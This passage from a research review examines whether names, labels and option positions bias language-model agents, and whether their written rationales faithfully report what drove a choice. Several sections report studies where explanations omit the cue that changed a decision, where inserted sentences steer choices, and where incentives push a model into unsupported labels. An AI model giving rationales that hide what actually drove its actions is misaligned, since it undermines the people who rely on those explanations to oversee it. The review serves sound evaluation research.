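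| | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shown | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Labels hidden | 67.1% | 23.8% |

Jeong and colleagues take the last figure to confirm that the model struggles once it can't use shortcuts based on labels and order. That is hard to believe, because the model did nearly as well when only one cue was missing, so it evidently knew many of the answers. With four options, blind guessing would score 25%. A scoring program that matched unlabelled, shuffled answers to the wrong options would produce about the same figure, and the result alone can't rule this out. Anyone who uses codes should check by hand that the program maps answers back to the right options.

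In another test, Jeong and colleagues found clearer evidence of a position effect. Accuracy fell from 67% to 53% when they moved the correct answers to the positions that the model chose least often. They propose asking the model many questions with no content, recording which positions it favours, and placing the correct answers accordingly. The equivalent for the farm is to show the agent the codes without any harvests and see whether it favours one. Every plot should also appear equally often in each position.

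An agent's position preferences probably matter most when it is unsure. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of option bias in multiple-choice tests, answers flipped less often as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was 75% or lower. Names also tend to matter most when the evidence is weak, so a position effect is easy to mistake for a name effect.

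Format can also matter. Kang, Baek and colleagues report in *When Format Changes Meaning* that small formatting changes led even GPT-4o to give different answers to questions with the same meaning.

### Why changing "A" and "B" tests something else

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or preventing the deletion of OpenAI's model weights, and fitted a numerical value to each outcome. They then changed the tags on the two options from A and B to Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, or other pairs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted values stayed strongly correlated across all the tags.

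However, the tags only labelled the options, and the full description of the sick child appeared under every tag. On the farm, this is like changing "Plot A: Arid Desert" to "Plot 1: Arid Desert". The agent can still reject the plot because of the word "arid". If a model preferred an outcome only because of one attractive word in its description, changing the tag wouldn't remove that preference. The test is good evidence that the preferences don't depend on the tags, but it doesn't show how they depend on the wording of the outcomes.

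The method also averages out some of the effects measured in the SCOPE pilot. Mazeika and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers. When the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o often chose A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B, regardless of which outcome had that tag. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, so the fitted values can stay stable even though the tag decides many individual answers.

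Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always picks A is expressing indifference, because the averaged answers fit the rest of its choices much better. This is plausible for choices between abstract outcomes. But someone who relies on an agent's single decision gets whichever option was in the favoured position, so the averaged result doesn't describe the decision they get.

### When any rewording changes some answers

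Even an edit that preserves the meaning and introduces no codes can change an answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh changed the names in 677 school mathematics problems or wrote the numbers differently. Three small open models gave different answers 29 to 45% of the time, though rewording the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. A changed answer after renaming therefore does not by itself show that a model was relying on what the original names suggested.

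Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared rewording with changes of layout. They tested ten models on three benchmarks, with two ways of running an agent. A few repeats with different paraphrasing models brought the total to 68 combinations, or cells. Each question appeared in its original form and in five edited forms that were meant to keep the same correct answer. Two edits changed meaningful words, by paraphrasing the question or substituting synonyms. The other three edits reordered the sentences, changed the formatting or added an irrelevant sentence.

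If I is the share of final answers that differ from the original answer, the gap in each cell is

Δ = ½ (I_paraphrase + I_synonym) − ⅓ (I_reorder + I_format + I_irrelevant)

After matching the two groups of edits for size, Zhang and Guo found an average gap of 19.7 points (median 15.5). The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

The average depends heavily on one family of models. In the 48 cells without Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points, which implies a gap of about 40 points in the 20 Qwen cells. Zhang and Guo had set aside a new Qwen model for checking, and on that model the gap was only about 1 point in the four cells where they had expected a clear one. They call this check a success because the combined results still showed a strong pattern, but those results include the original cells.

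Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question. A small Qwen model wrote them and another Qwen model checked them. Where the meaning did change, the answer should have changed too, whereas changing line breaks is unlikely to alter the meaning. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the 20-point figure shouldn't be treated as a general estimate.

Anonymisation edits meaningful words, for example by replacing "Arid Desert" with Q2, so comparing it with a change of formatting would overstate the effect of the codes. The fair comparison is a placebo renaming, which replaces the names with other meaningful names that create the same expectation. "Arid Desert" might become "Parched Wasteland", and "Productive Grassland" might become "Fertile Meadow".

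Similar comparisons have overturned results elsewhere. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper also re-examined an earlier study of medical prompts, comparing its changes with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the text. Only five of 120 tests showed a significant effect, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method can detect real effects, since it found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

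The table shows how a placebo would work on the farm, using invented figures for 100 decisions. Under the original names, 60 of those decisions were for Grassland.

| Second version | Switched to Desert | Switched to Grassland | Total changed | Net shift to Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same names again | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Placebo names | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Codes | 30 | 5 | 35 | 25 |

The codes produced 25 more changes than the repeats did, but the names' meaning may not explain all 25, because the placebo produced eight extra changes through rewording alone. The codes mostly moved choices away from the plot with the attractive name, as we would expect if agents had been choosing it partly for its name, whereas the placebo moved choices equally in both directions.

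The net change in accuracy shouldn't replace the total number of changed answers. *perturber* (2026) reports that one type of edit changed around fifty answers but left each model's overall accuracy almost the same, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

A placebo works only if the new names create the same expectation. As with neutral endings, the experimenter can check this by leaving out the harvests, and several sets of names are better than one. To control for codes being less familiar than ordinary words, the experimenter could also replace irrelevant names, such as those of the farm's owners, with codes while keeping the plots' names.

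### Names that fill a silence

Wang and Song used this kind of matching in their main experiment. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, inserted either a famous name or a matched control name, and asked the three models to label only what the text stated or clearly implied. The controls included people with the same first name or surname, and invented names that suggested the same region and gender. Any extra effect of the famous name should therefore come from what the model had learned about that person.

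Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model gave the celebrity's real details for these texts. Other texts contained no relevant information, so the correct label was "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave that answer for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna never filled in these details for the invented names, but it filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden.

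Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so they would have passed a check against an encyclopedia. They were mistakes only because the instructions limited the model to the text.

The pattern resembles the result in *Identity or Evidence?*, where names mattered more as words were removed from the passage. But the contradictory evidence was easy to read, as it was in the reversed clinical trials, so the result is weak evidence about cases where observations are noisy or conflicting.

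Incentives made the problem worse. When the prompt promised a bonus for every specific label, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate for occupation rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed raised it to 25.7%. Names may similarly look more influential when an agent has to choose a plot and has no option to say that it can't tell.

Wang and Song also tested a check that runs each text twice, once with the name shown and once with it masked. If the labels differ, the check flags the text and keeps the label from the masked run.

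| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| False alarms | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy before the check | 98.5% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy after the check | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Claude had flags even though it never filled in a celebrity's occupation, age or country. These flags probably came mostly from gender, which all three models often guessed from first names.

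The check works well here because Wang and Song wrote the texts so that nobody needed the name to label them correctly. In the credit-rating study, however, keeping the masked answer would have made the predictions worse. A disagreement between the named and masked runs identifies a case to examine, but deciding which answer to keep requires knowing whether the name was legitimate evidence.

### What a changed or unchanged choice shows

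A single changed choice is weak evidence that a name influenced the agent, because the agent might have chosen differently on a repeat with the original names. Stronger evidence requires many runs with random codes and balanced positions, more changes than a placebo renaming produces, and a shift away from the option the name favoured. If the coded version also kept every fact the decision required, the meaning of the name very likely influenced the choice, though that influence may have been reasonable.

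If an agent makes the same choice after codes replace the names, it may have ignored the names, but it may also have recognised the options behind their codes. The harvests may have been so decisive that no reasonable prior could have changed the choice, and the agent might still follow names when the evidence is weaker. Two effects may also have cancelled, for example if the codes removed a bias against Desert but also moved Desert to a position that the agent dislikes. An agent that always picks the first option may also make the same choice under every set of names, without using the harvests at all.

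Swapping the two plots' harvests, once under names and once under codes, resolves some of this. If the agent changes its choice to match the swap under codes but not under names, it can use the evidence, but something about the names is stopping it. If it doesn't change its choice in either version, it has a problem that neutral labels won't fix. If it does in both, any remaining difference between names and codes probably comes from close decisions.

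## Do agents' explanations show what they relied on?

Swapping names and harvests takes many runs, while reading an agent's rationale takes a minute. Whether the rationale can replace the runs depends on which of three claims we want to test. The first is that the rationale mentions the harvests. The second is that it influences the choice, so that a different rationale would have led to a different plot. The third is that it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that changed the decision. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

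### How a rationale can control a choice and still omit its cause

Suppose the desert plot yields 10, 2 and 9 sacks and the grassland plot yields 5, 5 and 5. The desert plot has the higher average, 7 against 5, but the grassland plot is steadier. The agent writes "Productive Grassland gives the steadier harvest, so it is the safer choice" and picks it. The experimenter then swaps the two names in both the history and the options. This time the agent writes "Productive Grassland has the higher average" and picks the other plot, which now has that name.

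Both rationales describe real harvests correctly. They may also influence the choice. To test this, the experimenter can restore the original names and, just before the final decision, replace the sentence about steadiness with one about averages. If the agent then switches to the desert plot, the written reason affected its choice.

But swapping the names was enough to reverse the agent's choice. The name led the agent to one statistic or the other, and that statistic led it to the plot. The rationales therefore influenced the decision, but the names appeared in neither of them.

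Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without having influenced the choice. An agent might pick Grassland without writing anything and, when asked why, reply that it went by the name. That reply may be faithful, but the agent gave it after choosing.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for both properties, which makes their results easy to misread. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses it for whether the reasoning causally contributes to the answer, which is influence in the sense used here. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) has a definition closer to naming the cause. An experimenter adds one factor Δ to a prompt, which changes the decision from Y to Y′ or leaves it alone, and the model then writes an explanation. The explanation is faithful if

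(Y′ differs from Y) and (the explanation mentions Δ) are both true or both false

The definition is a little harsh because it counts an explanation as unfaithful whenever the agent mentions Δ without changing its decision, even if the agent considered Δ, found it too weak to matter and said so.

### What rationales mention

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) traces much of this work to two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that biasing features in a prompt swayed models' answers, and that the models' explanations supporting those answers did not mention the bias. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their reasoning by making the models answer early or removing steps from the reasoning.

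More recent results show that models' explanations can omit facts that influenced a decision and can also mention facts that often didn't change it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed facts about a decision and checked whether the models' rationales mentioned the changes. The models nearly always mentioned some changes, such as the removal of a cost (97–100% of rationales), but other changes substantially affected decisions without appearing in the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a raised probability in 92–97% of rationales, although its decision changed in only 30% of cases.

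The Sonnet result is a less serious failure than the omissions. A person who says "the risk has gone up, but I would still go ahead" has mentioned a factor that didn't change the decision, but has said nothing false. A caveat in the study is that changed numbers are easier to name than changes spread through prose.

Whether an agent's explanation mentions what it relied on may depend on where the information came from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with cues about which option a user preferred. With the default system prompt, every model was less likely to write that it would act on the preference when the cue came from a tool than when it came in the user's message. Implicit cues also produced fewer such statements than explicit ones. An agent usually reads its history through tools, and an option's name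 is at best an implicit cue, so the agent's explanation may be least informative when a name influenced its choice. This is a guess, because the study tested stated and implied preferences, not names.

### Does the written reasoning influence the action?

An October 2026 study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tests influence directly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moves around a 9 × 9 grid, where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees the whole grid at every step, so it has nothing to explore. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and the experimenters can calculate the best move from any position.

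They first tried to separate what the model believes from what it does. To estimate its beliefs, they used probes, which are small programs that learn to read facts such as the model's position from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To estimate how much the model values each situation, they worked backwards from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

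R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

where both expectations use the estimated beliefs. In the paper's worked example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and the model moves right, which has a value of 2.47, so R is 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the experimenters forced a move before reasoning and 0.27 after reasoning. The probes' accuracy at identifying the model's exact position in unfamiliar situations fell from 35% to 13%. Reasoning seems to have improved the moves without making the model's internal representation of the grid easier to decode. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, so the gap may partly reflect errors in those estimates.

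The experimenters also asked the model direct questions about the grid. In three cases, the model had moved into a wall but correctly answered that the wall blocked its way. The questions came in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked. Either way, a correct answer about the evidence doesn't show that the model used the evidence to choose its move.

### When the preference settles

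To track how the decision formed, the experimenters cut off the reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose a move at each one. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and the median settling point was 49% of the way through.

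In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text announced a final choice, the model's preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. After it settled, the share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68% to 29%, and the share working out a solution rose from 25% to 45%. A reader could easily mistake this later reasoning for the origin of the choice.

Some of the second half of the reasoning may have been a real check that found no mistake, so it would be too strong to call that half a rationalisation. The settling point is the model's last change of preference, which nobody can identify until the reasoning is over. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it had a 9% chance of switching at least once afterwards.

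### Transplanted reasoning and inserted sentences

In 396 cases, the experimenters then combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move associated with the added reasoning, compared with 13–17% for the prompt's original move. This held whether they added the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice to the intended action in only 1% of cases.

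However, the transplanted text contains more than reasons. Early reasoning mostly describes the grid, so the transplant may also give the model false information about where it is, which could explain part of the effect. The result still shows that the model often follows its written record over the grid in the prompt.

In a smaller test, the experimenters inserted a one-sentence claim that the grid had been rechecked and that the model's second-favourite move was correct. They counted how often the model's preference switched to that move, excluding cases where the model eventually made it.

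| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A placebo sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. This shows that the content of the inserted sentence caused most of the switches. The sentence that named a move was less effective when the model already strongly preferred a move, but it still worked more than half the time.

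All of these tests forced the model to choose immediately. If it could have kept reasoning, it might have noticed that the inserted sentence was wrong and returned to its earlier preference. The percentages therefore measure the sentence's effect on the model's preference at that point, not on the move it would finally make.

This is good evidence that written reasoning influences decisions, but little evidence that it is faithful, because the experimenters changed the text and observed the move. To test faithfulness, they would have to change something the agent ought to report, such as the position of a wall or the name of an option, and check whether the agent cites it in the rationale when the move changes. On the farm, an attractive name could cause the agent to write "the grassland is steadier", and that sentence could then control the choice as the inserted sentences did. The more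 strongly the writing influences the choice, the more easily a name can affect the choice through it without the agent giving the name as a reason.

The inserted sentence contained no reason for the move except a claim to have checked, and the model followed it. If the model had then explained the move by describing a route to the key, its explanation would have left out the sentence that caused the switch.

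### Judges and the labels they see

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed labels and measured both choices and explanations. Five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) judged pairs of summaries and explained their verdicts. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them to be ties and the other 92.

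The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels that attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older method, with those labels swapped, or with placebo badges that looked credible but carried no information. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave a direct verdict. No judge declared a tie in these direct verdicts, although the prompt allowed it.

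| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Exchanged labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges don't seem to have followed the labels' meaning. If they had, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. The paper is inconsistent on this point, reporting almost no movement towards the misleading label in one passage and describing the same judges as strongly anchored by it in another. It is unclear why any pair of labels should favour summary 1.

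Tapwal and colleagues measure anchoring as the share of all movement, relative to the unlabelled verdicts, that goes towards the option the label favours:

anchoring = (movement towards the favoured option) / (movement towards it + movement towards the other option + movement into ties)

The share of movement that goes towards the favoured summary can be large even when the movement is tiny. Under the study's most resistant procedure, Qwen moved 1.0 percentage point towards the favoured summary and 0.3 points towards the other, so its score was 1.0 / 1.3, or 0.77. Under the direct procedure, it moved 29 points, all towards the favoured summary, and scored 1. The scores look similar, although Qwen moved 29 times as far towards the favoured summary under the direct procedure. The study also reports the movement in points, which is the better figure to compare.

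The evidence about explanations is weaker than the paper's title suggests. To find cases where the explanation changed but the verdict didn't, Tapwal and colleagues checked whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the opposite one. The share that matched the favoured label was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the others. A share below 0.5 means that explanations matched the opposite description at least as often, so it is weak evidence that they followed the label. A comparison with explanations from unlabelled runs would help, because one description may resemble the language of all summary reviews.

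They also report that explanations changed greatly, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. Their formula is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so a value of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which would make the two explanations close to opposites. That is hard to believe of two short texts that defend the same verdict on the same summaries, so the reported figures may not be on the formula's scale.

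### Writing down the evidence first

In the resistant procedure, which Tapwal and colleagues call "Proof-Before-Preference", the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. The program then locks the notes so the judge can't revise them. Finally, the judge scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

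With this procedure, the judges declared ties in 82 to 94% of cases under every set of labels, and split the rest almost evenly. When asked to consider the same four criteria without locking any notes, they declared ties in 71 to 84% of cases without labels but only 7 to 24% with any labels, so thinking in an orderly format was not enough to keep the labels from swaying them.

These comparisons may overstate how well locking works. When the two summaries are equally good, a judge that declares a tie every time gets a perfect result. A harder test would give the worse summary the more attractive label and check whether the judge still chooses the better summary. The study also reports no confidence intervals, and the judges are small models by current standards.

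On the farm, the equivalent would be to have the agent record each plot's yields before it is asked to choose, lock that record, and then have the agent decide from it. The lock prevents the agent from rewriting its notes to suit its choice, but a plot's name can still affect the notes as the agent writes them. The judges' prompts still showed the labels at that stage. Locking the notes and also replacing the plot names with codes would address both problems.

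### Asking for a reason can change the choice

Asking a model to explain its decision may change the decision. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested this with 20 models and three pairs of gambles, one of which offered a choice between a certain $3,500 and an 80% chance of $5,000. Each gamble also had a version with losses instead of gains. The models either read the odds or saw a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. They gave their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation.

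Models trained in mathematical reasoning mostly chose like an agent that maximises its expected payoff, while conversational models were much less consistent. Among the leading commercial models, the correlation with that agent was 0.86 or more for the reasoning models and below 0.5 for the rest. All of the commercial models chose less like the agent when past outcomes replaced the odds, but the conversational ones shifted much further. The open reasoning models also shifted considerably.

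Some of these shifts are justified. One pair of gambles offers a 33% chance of $100, worth $33.00 on average, or a 34% chance of $96, worth $32.64. With 20 outcomes listed from each gamble, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $14.6, so the slightly worse gamble will have the higher average in the list almost half the time. An agent that chooses it in those cases has used its evidence properly. It is therefore fairer to judge the agent's choice by the averages in the displayed list than by the true odds.

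Most models chose more like the ideal agent when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement, especially in conversational models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with none. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed.

Ge and colleagues did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it. Their prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and many models may have written the letter first. If they did, the explanation came too late to affect the letter, and the request for an explanation must have caused the change.

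In experiments with names and codes, the request for reasons has to be the same in every condition. If an experimenter collects decisions without asking for reasons and then reruns the agent to ask for them, the agent may make a different decision and explain that one instead.

### Looking inside the model instead

The grid experiment gives some reason to doubt that a model's internal activations are a better source than its written reasons. The activations at the end of a stretch of reasoning predicted how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. But editing those activations to push the model towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random edit of the same size. Entirely replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens succeeded in 21% of cases, still far less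 often than inserting one sentence.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* does not conclude that the model ignores this information, because the edits covered only certain layers and directions, and a better edit might work. But being able to read something from a model's activations is evidence that the information is present, not that the model used it to decide.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use activations differently, to see whether an agent has settled into a course of action. Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions by searching for and reading documents, ten times per question. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the activations h at the last token and averaged the similarity over all pairs of runs:

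similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The measure compares separate runs, and ten runs give 45 pairs. The settling point in the grid instead follows one run as it unfolds. The number of steps the agent took varied less on questions with higher similarity (a correlation of −0.35). Two other models showed the same relationship, as did Llama on a second set of questions.

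The limits Mehta and Datta report are more useful here than the correlation. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar activations, and the similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better (−0.63) than the similarity of the activations did. After they controlled for that text, the activations had almost no remaining relationship with stability. On hard questions, there was no relationship even before that control (−0.02).

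The measure also can't distinguish a sound decision from a repeated mistake. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mehta and Datta call early settling "premature" only if it prevents the agent from using evidence that would have changed its course, and they say they never observed this directly in their experiments. They also don't claim that activations faithfully explain the model's reasoning.

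In one experiment, researchers tried to change how settled the agent was by telling it, at the third step, to commit to a strategy. The number of steps varied 28% less than when the agent was given neutral filler text of the same length. But the filler had apparently increased variation. Compared with the ordinary agent, variation fell by only 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy didn't improve.

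On the farm, high similarity between runs would be just as ambiguous. The runs might agree because the agent read the same harvests each time or the same names. To find out which, the experimenter would have to swap one and keep the other fixed.

### Rationales before and after anonymisation

Suppose an agent writes "grassland is naturally fertile" when it sees the names and "K yielded 8 sacks against 3" when it sees codes. Its explanation would change even if the harvests had decided both runs, because an agent that sees only codes can't cite the names and has to cite the harvests or invent something. The change therefore doesn't show what the agent relied on when it saw the names, or that the codes made it switch from names to evidence.

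The choices provide the information that the rationales lack. The table assumes enough repeats and placebo renamings, and codes that kept every relevant fact.

| Plot chosen under names and codes | Rationale under names | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Cites only the harvests | The rationale probably left out the influence of the name |
| Different | Cites the name | The rationale agrees with the experiment |
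| Same | Cites the name | The name may have been unnecessary, since the harvests led to the same choice without it |
| Same | Cites only the harvests | The agent may have used the harvests, but it may also have recognised the plots behind their codes |

The rationale under codes appears nowhere in the table because it would cite the harvests in every row.

A transplant like the one in the grid could show whether a name affects the agent's choice through its written reasoning. The experimenter takes the reasoning from a coded run, cuts it off before it announces a choice, replaces the codes with the names, and inserts it into the named run. In an invented example, the agent picks Grassland in 70% of named runs with its own reasoning, 30% of named runs with the transplanted reasoning, and 20% of coded runs. Of the 50-point difference between named and coded runs, 40 points then depend on what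 the agent wrote and 10 on the names it still saw when it chose. A real test would also need the reverse transplant. Even a 40-point effect through the writing wouldn't make the original rationale faithful, because the rationale might never have mentioned the name.

### What rationales are still good for

Agents' explanations are useful for exposing mistakes that a reader can check. If an agent writes that Desert yielded 3 sacks when the history shows 8, the explanation contains an error, whatever the agent's real reason was. Explanations can also expose knowledge from outside the prompt. Claude's remark about KRAS drugs in the gene-ranking test revealed such knowledge, but it didn't show how much that knowledge had raised the gene's rank.

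Experimenters can also use agents' explanations to choose which factor to vary next. If an agent says the desert plot is risky, they have a reason to test whether the word "arid" affected its choice. If an agent says it chose by name, that is stronger evidence that names mattered than silence about names is that they didn't. This is because agents often seem to leave out factors that influenced them. The claim still needs a test, because models also mention factors that make little difference.

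A model's reports can help predict its behaviour even if they don't explain it. In the grid, the experimenters tried to predict when a model that currently preferred a good move was about to switch to a worse one. Adding the model's answers to questions about the grid raised a standard score for such predictions from 0.27 to 0.33, where random guessing would score about 0.07. In the biochemical experiments, the beliefs that Akke and colleagues inferred from the agents' reasoning agreed well with the ingredients the agents selected. This agreement makes a rationale a useful record of which choice an agent favours, though an ingredient's name could have shaped both the stated belief and the selection.

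Rationales are least useful when they all give the same reason. In the first stage of *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, models attributed 92–100% of their choices to expected value, so the label couldn't distinguish models that responded to changed facts from models that didn't. "I chose the plot with the best harvests" probably has the same problem, because nearly any agent on the farm could write it. Jia, who tested causal state binding, also doesn't claim that the written trace reveals the model's internal mechanism.

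Because written reasoning can influence a choice, changing what the agent writes may improve its decisions even if nobody trusts its explanations. For example, an agent that has to list both plots' yields before it chooses has both figures available to compare. The experimenter can test whether it uses the list by changing one of the yields.

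## When should agents use their priors, and can they weigh them well?

An agent with no expectations has to learn everything by trial and error, which takes a long time when there are many options or trials are expensive. Expectations based on names can therefore help, although most of the experiments so far treated the influence of names as a possible mistake.

### What agents lose without names

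Müller (2025), in *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration*, tested how much names and descriptions help an agent choose tools. In each round of a bandit game, Gemini 2.0 Flash saw a user's request and a list of tools, chose a tool, and got a reward of 0 or 1. The tools were listed as numbers alone, as names such as "Data Analyzer", as numbers with descriptions, or as names with descriptions. In the simplest version, the model got the same request ten times, to find a growth pattern in sales figures. Choosing the Data Analyzer earned a reward 90% of the time, the text formatter 50% and the image resizer 60%.

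Agents that saw only numbers earned the least in all four versions of the game, including two in which the set of tools changed partway through. This is unsurprising, because the best tool always matched the request. Agents that saw names could infer the best tool from them, while agents with only numbers had to find it from a few noisy rewards. The experiment shows that accurate names are valuable, but it didn't test misleading ones. Each condition had only five to seven runs, and the paper is inconsistent about how agents did with names but no descriptions when the tools stayed fixed. They did nearly as well as agents with names and descriptions according to the main text, but about as badly as agents with only numbers according to the appendix.

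In one run, the Data Analyzer had just earned nothing, and the agent wrote that this could be due to chance and chose it again. That was reasonable. Suppose the agent was 95% sure that the tool worked 90% of the time, and otherwise expected it to work 55% of the time. A failure is 4.5 times as likely at the lower rate, so the odds that the tool works 90% of the time fall from 19:1 to about 4:1. Agents that saw only numbered actions also had expectations, but with less basis. For example, one decided to assume that "Action 1" was a general-purpose tool.

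Müller also explains mathematically why descriptions help. Linear UCB, or LinUCB, is a version of UCB that predicts rewards from a weighted sum of features, and its regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights it has to learn. With a separate weight for each of K tools, it has to learn d_q + K + 1 weights, where d_q is the number of request features. If it instead uses d_desc features of the tools' descriptions, it has to learn d_q + d_desc + 2 weights, however many tools there are. For 1,000 tools, with 20 features each for requests and descriptions, that is 1,021 weights without descriptions and 42 with them. The argument relies on tools with similar descriptions earning similar rewards, which would not hold if the descriptions were misleading.

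In Müller's simulation with six tools, total regret after 10,000 rounds was around 1 with descriptions and over 1,000 without. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of descriptions, because the version without them could never learn that different requests need different tools. It adds a score for the request to a score for the tool, so apart from its bonus for uncertainty, it ranks the tools in the same order for every request.

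In a larger test, 100 requests each had one correct tool among more than 10,000. A search program that compared the requests with the tools' names and descriptions ranked the correct tool first 75% of the time. When Gemini chose from the program's top five, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. An agent couldn't try 10,000 tools one by one, so it needs some prior to decide which to try.

### Proposing options worth testing

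Harris and Slivkins found that models are good at narrowing down a large set of options. In their film task, a model proposes 10 or 19 films out of 1,682, and UCB1 then has 1,000 rounds to learn which of these a user likes. Rewards range from 0 to 1 and come from the user's ratings, some of which were estimated statistically. The table gives the average total reward over 943 users.

| Source of the candidates | 10 films | 19 films |
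|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| One random film from each genre | – | 617 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |

Some of the models' advantage may come from their priors about which films are popular. Harris and Slivkins told a model to disregard popularity, and the rewards didn't change significantly. Either popularity mattered little or the model didn't follow the instruction.

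Models also proposed useful answers to open-ended questions, such as what makes a life fulfilling. Each proposal was scored by its similarity to a hidden answer that GPT-4 had written. The models averaged about 0.5 to 0.6, while a random baseline scored below 0.1. That baseline is easy to beat because it picks random points in a mathematical space of meanings, most of which probably don't correspond to a sensible answer.

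Choosing from results was harder. GPT-5 mini always identified which of five buttons had the best average. But in a task with meaningful situations and actions, such as whether to eat a food item or leave the room, the models did worse than a linear regression that was right only about 70% of the time.

These results suggest letting the model propose options and a statistical algorithm such as UCB1 choose among them. Names then influence which options the algorithm tests, but not how it evaluates the results. But UCB1 can't choose an option that the model never proposed. GPT-5.4 rarely tried the best ligand in the chemical experiments when it was shown the real names, and it might have left that ligand off a shortlist too.

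### When does a prior help?

A prior helps if it is accurate for this environment and yields to enough contrary evidence. A simple model makes both conditions more precise. Suppose the agent treats a plot's name as equivalent to n₀ imaginary harvests that average m₀ sacks. After n real harvests with an average of x̄, its estimate of the yield is

(n₀m₀ + nx̄) / (n₀ + n)

If real harvests vary independently around a true average μ with standard deviation σ, this estimate has a smaller expected squared error than x̄ alone whenever

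|m₀ − μ| < σ √(1/n + 2/n₀)

So a fairly inaccurate prior can still help if harvests are few or noisy, or if the agent gives the name little weight. With σ = 2 sacks and n₀ = n = 4, the prior helps if it is within about 1.7 sacks of the truth.

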